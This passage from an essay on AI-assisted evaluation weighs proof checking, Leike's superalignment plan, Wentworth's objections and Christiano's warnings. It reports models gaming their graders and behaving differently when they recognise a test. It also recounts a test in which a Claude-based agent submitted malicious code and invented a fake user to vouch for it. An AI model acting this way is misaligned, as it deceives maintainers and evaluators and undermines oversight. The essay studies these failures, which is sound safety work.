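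What remains for the evaluator is to check what the model has proved. Suppose a model proves this statement about a Python function:

for every n, the function returns a list of length n in which every item is an empty list

The faulty version from earlier sections, `[[]] * n`, satisfies the statement, so a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The mistake is in the statement, which should also require the n lists to be separate. An evaluator could find this omission by reading the one-line statement, without going through a proof that might be hundreds of lines long.

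Formal statements can mislead in less obvious ways. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can become a different claim. A theorem can also rest on contradictory assumptions, which makes it true but uninformative. To catch such errors, the evaluator has to understand the definitions as well as the statement. Many mathematicians can do this for a famous problem, but when a model has written the definitions for a new theory, understanding them could be most of the evaluator's work.

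Proof checking therefore meets the third premise unusually well, because evaluating a very long argument only requires judging a short text. It also removes the need for a critic that might leave a flaw unreported. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose lack this protection, and the models that Kong and colleagues tested as checkers accepted many invalid ones.

Developers can use programs for parts of other evaluations in the same way. For example, a simple script could have counted the runs that hit the output limit in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment. But nobody knows how to write "this research direction is promising" as a theorem, and a proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important.

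### Leike's case for assistance

In Leike's 2022 essay, assisted evaluation had to work only until people could supervise AI systems doing alignment research. He and Ilya Sutskever set out a broader plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new OpenAI team. AI assistance would still provide feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would also study how models apply what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise, and would train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. This plan relies less on each human judgment being right, because it includes ways to discover that training has gone wrong. Leike has continued to work on automating research, and co-authored a 2026 Anthropic project in which AI agents studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels.

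The results on research proposals are a problem for this plan because Leike wants people to use AI help to evaluate alignment research. If experienced researchers barely agree on which proposals are better, their preferences will be a noisy training signal, and the models tested so far could do little to improve it.

A defender of the plan could answer that the proposal is the hardest stage of research to judge. A finished project has code, data and results, and a critic can point to specific problems in each. People also fund research without agreeing on the best direction, and abandon projects that fail. This answer is reasonable for research that produces results soon, but weaker for questions about how future, more capable systems will behave, because someone might rely on a wrong conclusion before anyone discovers the error.

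Leike's view could be tested by giving one group of researchers critiques of a set of proposals, giving a second group only the proposals, and then carrying out the proposals to see which succeed. The results would strongly support the view if the assisted group picked the successful proposals more often, and still did so after a policy had been trained to win that group's approval.

### Wentworth's objection

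The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the approach more fundamentally. The computer scientist James Mickens had joked that using unreliable software to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), Wentworth applied the joke to plans that use one AI to keep another in check. He argued that if people don't know how to make a powerful AI trustworthy, adding a second one gives them two systems they can't trust.

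Recursive reward modeling can address part of this problem. An evaluator can use a critic's complaints without trusting the critic, as long as each complaint can be verified. If the critic reports that a program deletes the wrong file, for example, the evaluator can run the program and check. Developers can also reward the critic for finding flaws in the policy's work, so that it has no incentive to hide them. The critic also has a narrower task than the model it helps evaluate, so it may not need capabilities that are as dangerous.

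The answer fails when the critic points out no flaws, because the evaluator then has nothing to verify and has to trust that the critic looked properly and reported what it found. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest for approvals and for flaws that no single complaint can capture. Capable models also tend to make similar mistakes, so a second model may overlook the same flaw without intending to deceive.

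In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argued that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", meaning research by early advanced AI that looks like a solution to alignment but isn't one, and that people then rely on when they build stronger AI. This can happen without the AI scheming. His concern fits the finding that experts rated AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation, although those experts did notice the weaker content.

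His view would gain support if experts and critics together approved an AI-written piece of alignment research that later proved worthless, especially if critics from several developers had missed the problem. It would lose support if assisted evaluators regularly rejected polished but empty work that unaided experts had accepted.

### Christiano's support and later warning

Christiano helped invent RLHF and once led OpenAI's alignment work. When his former colleagues published their study of critiques in 2022, he wrote that using AI to help people notice subtle problems was a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems. He called the results a promising sign of life but not yet a convincing demonstration, and he expected a much clearer success to be possible soon.

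By November 2026, Christiano had said in a lecture in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field's account of the lecture adds, as a summary of the argument rather than a quotation, that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project, and a human maintainer had to decide whether to accept it. The agent then created a second identity that posed as a user of the product and supported the request. An evaluator might normally treat another user's comment as independent evidence, much as recursive reward modeling treats the assistant's report, but here the agent under evaluation had produced both the request and the comment supporting it.

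Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary that introduces his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. This resembles Leike's 2022 plan, but with much less time and lower expectations. Wentworth's objection also applies, because people would have to recognize a real solution when a model offered one.

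If Christiano is right, assisted evaluation should work well now and deteriorate as models get stronger. Developers could check for this by measuring, for each new generation of models, the share of serious flaws that assisted evaluators miss. A steady or falling share would favour Leike's view, while a rising share despite better critics would suggest that the method was reaching its limit.

Such measurements become harder to interpret if models know when they are being tested. Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A policy might then work carefully in the audit and less carefully elsewhere, so the audit would underestimate the share of missed flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*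 (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI later clarified that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.
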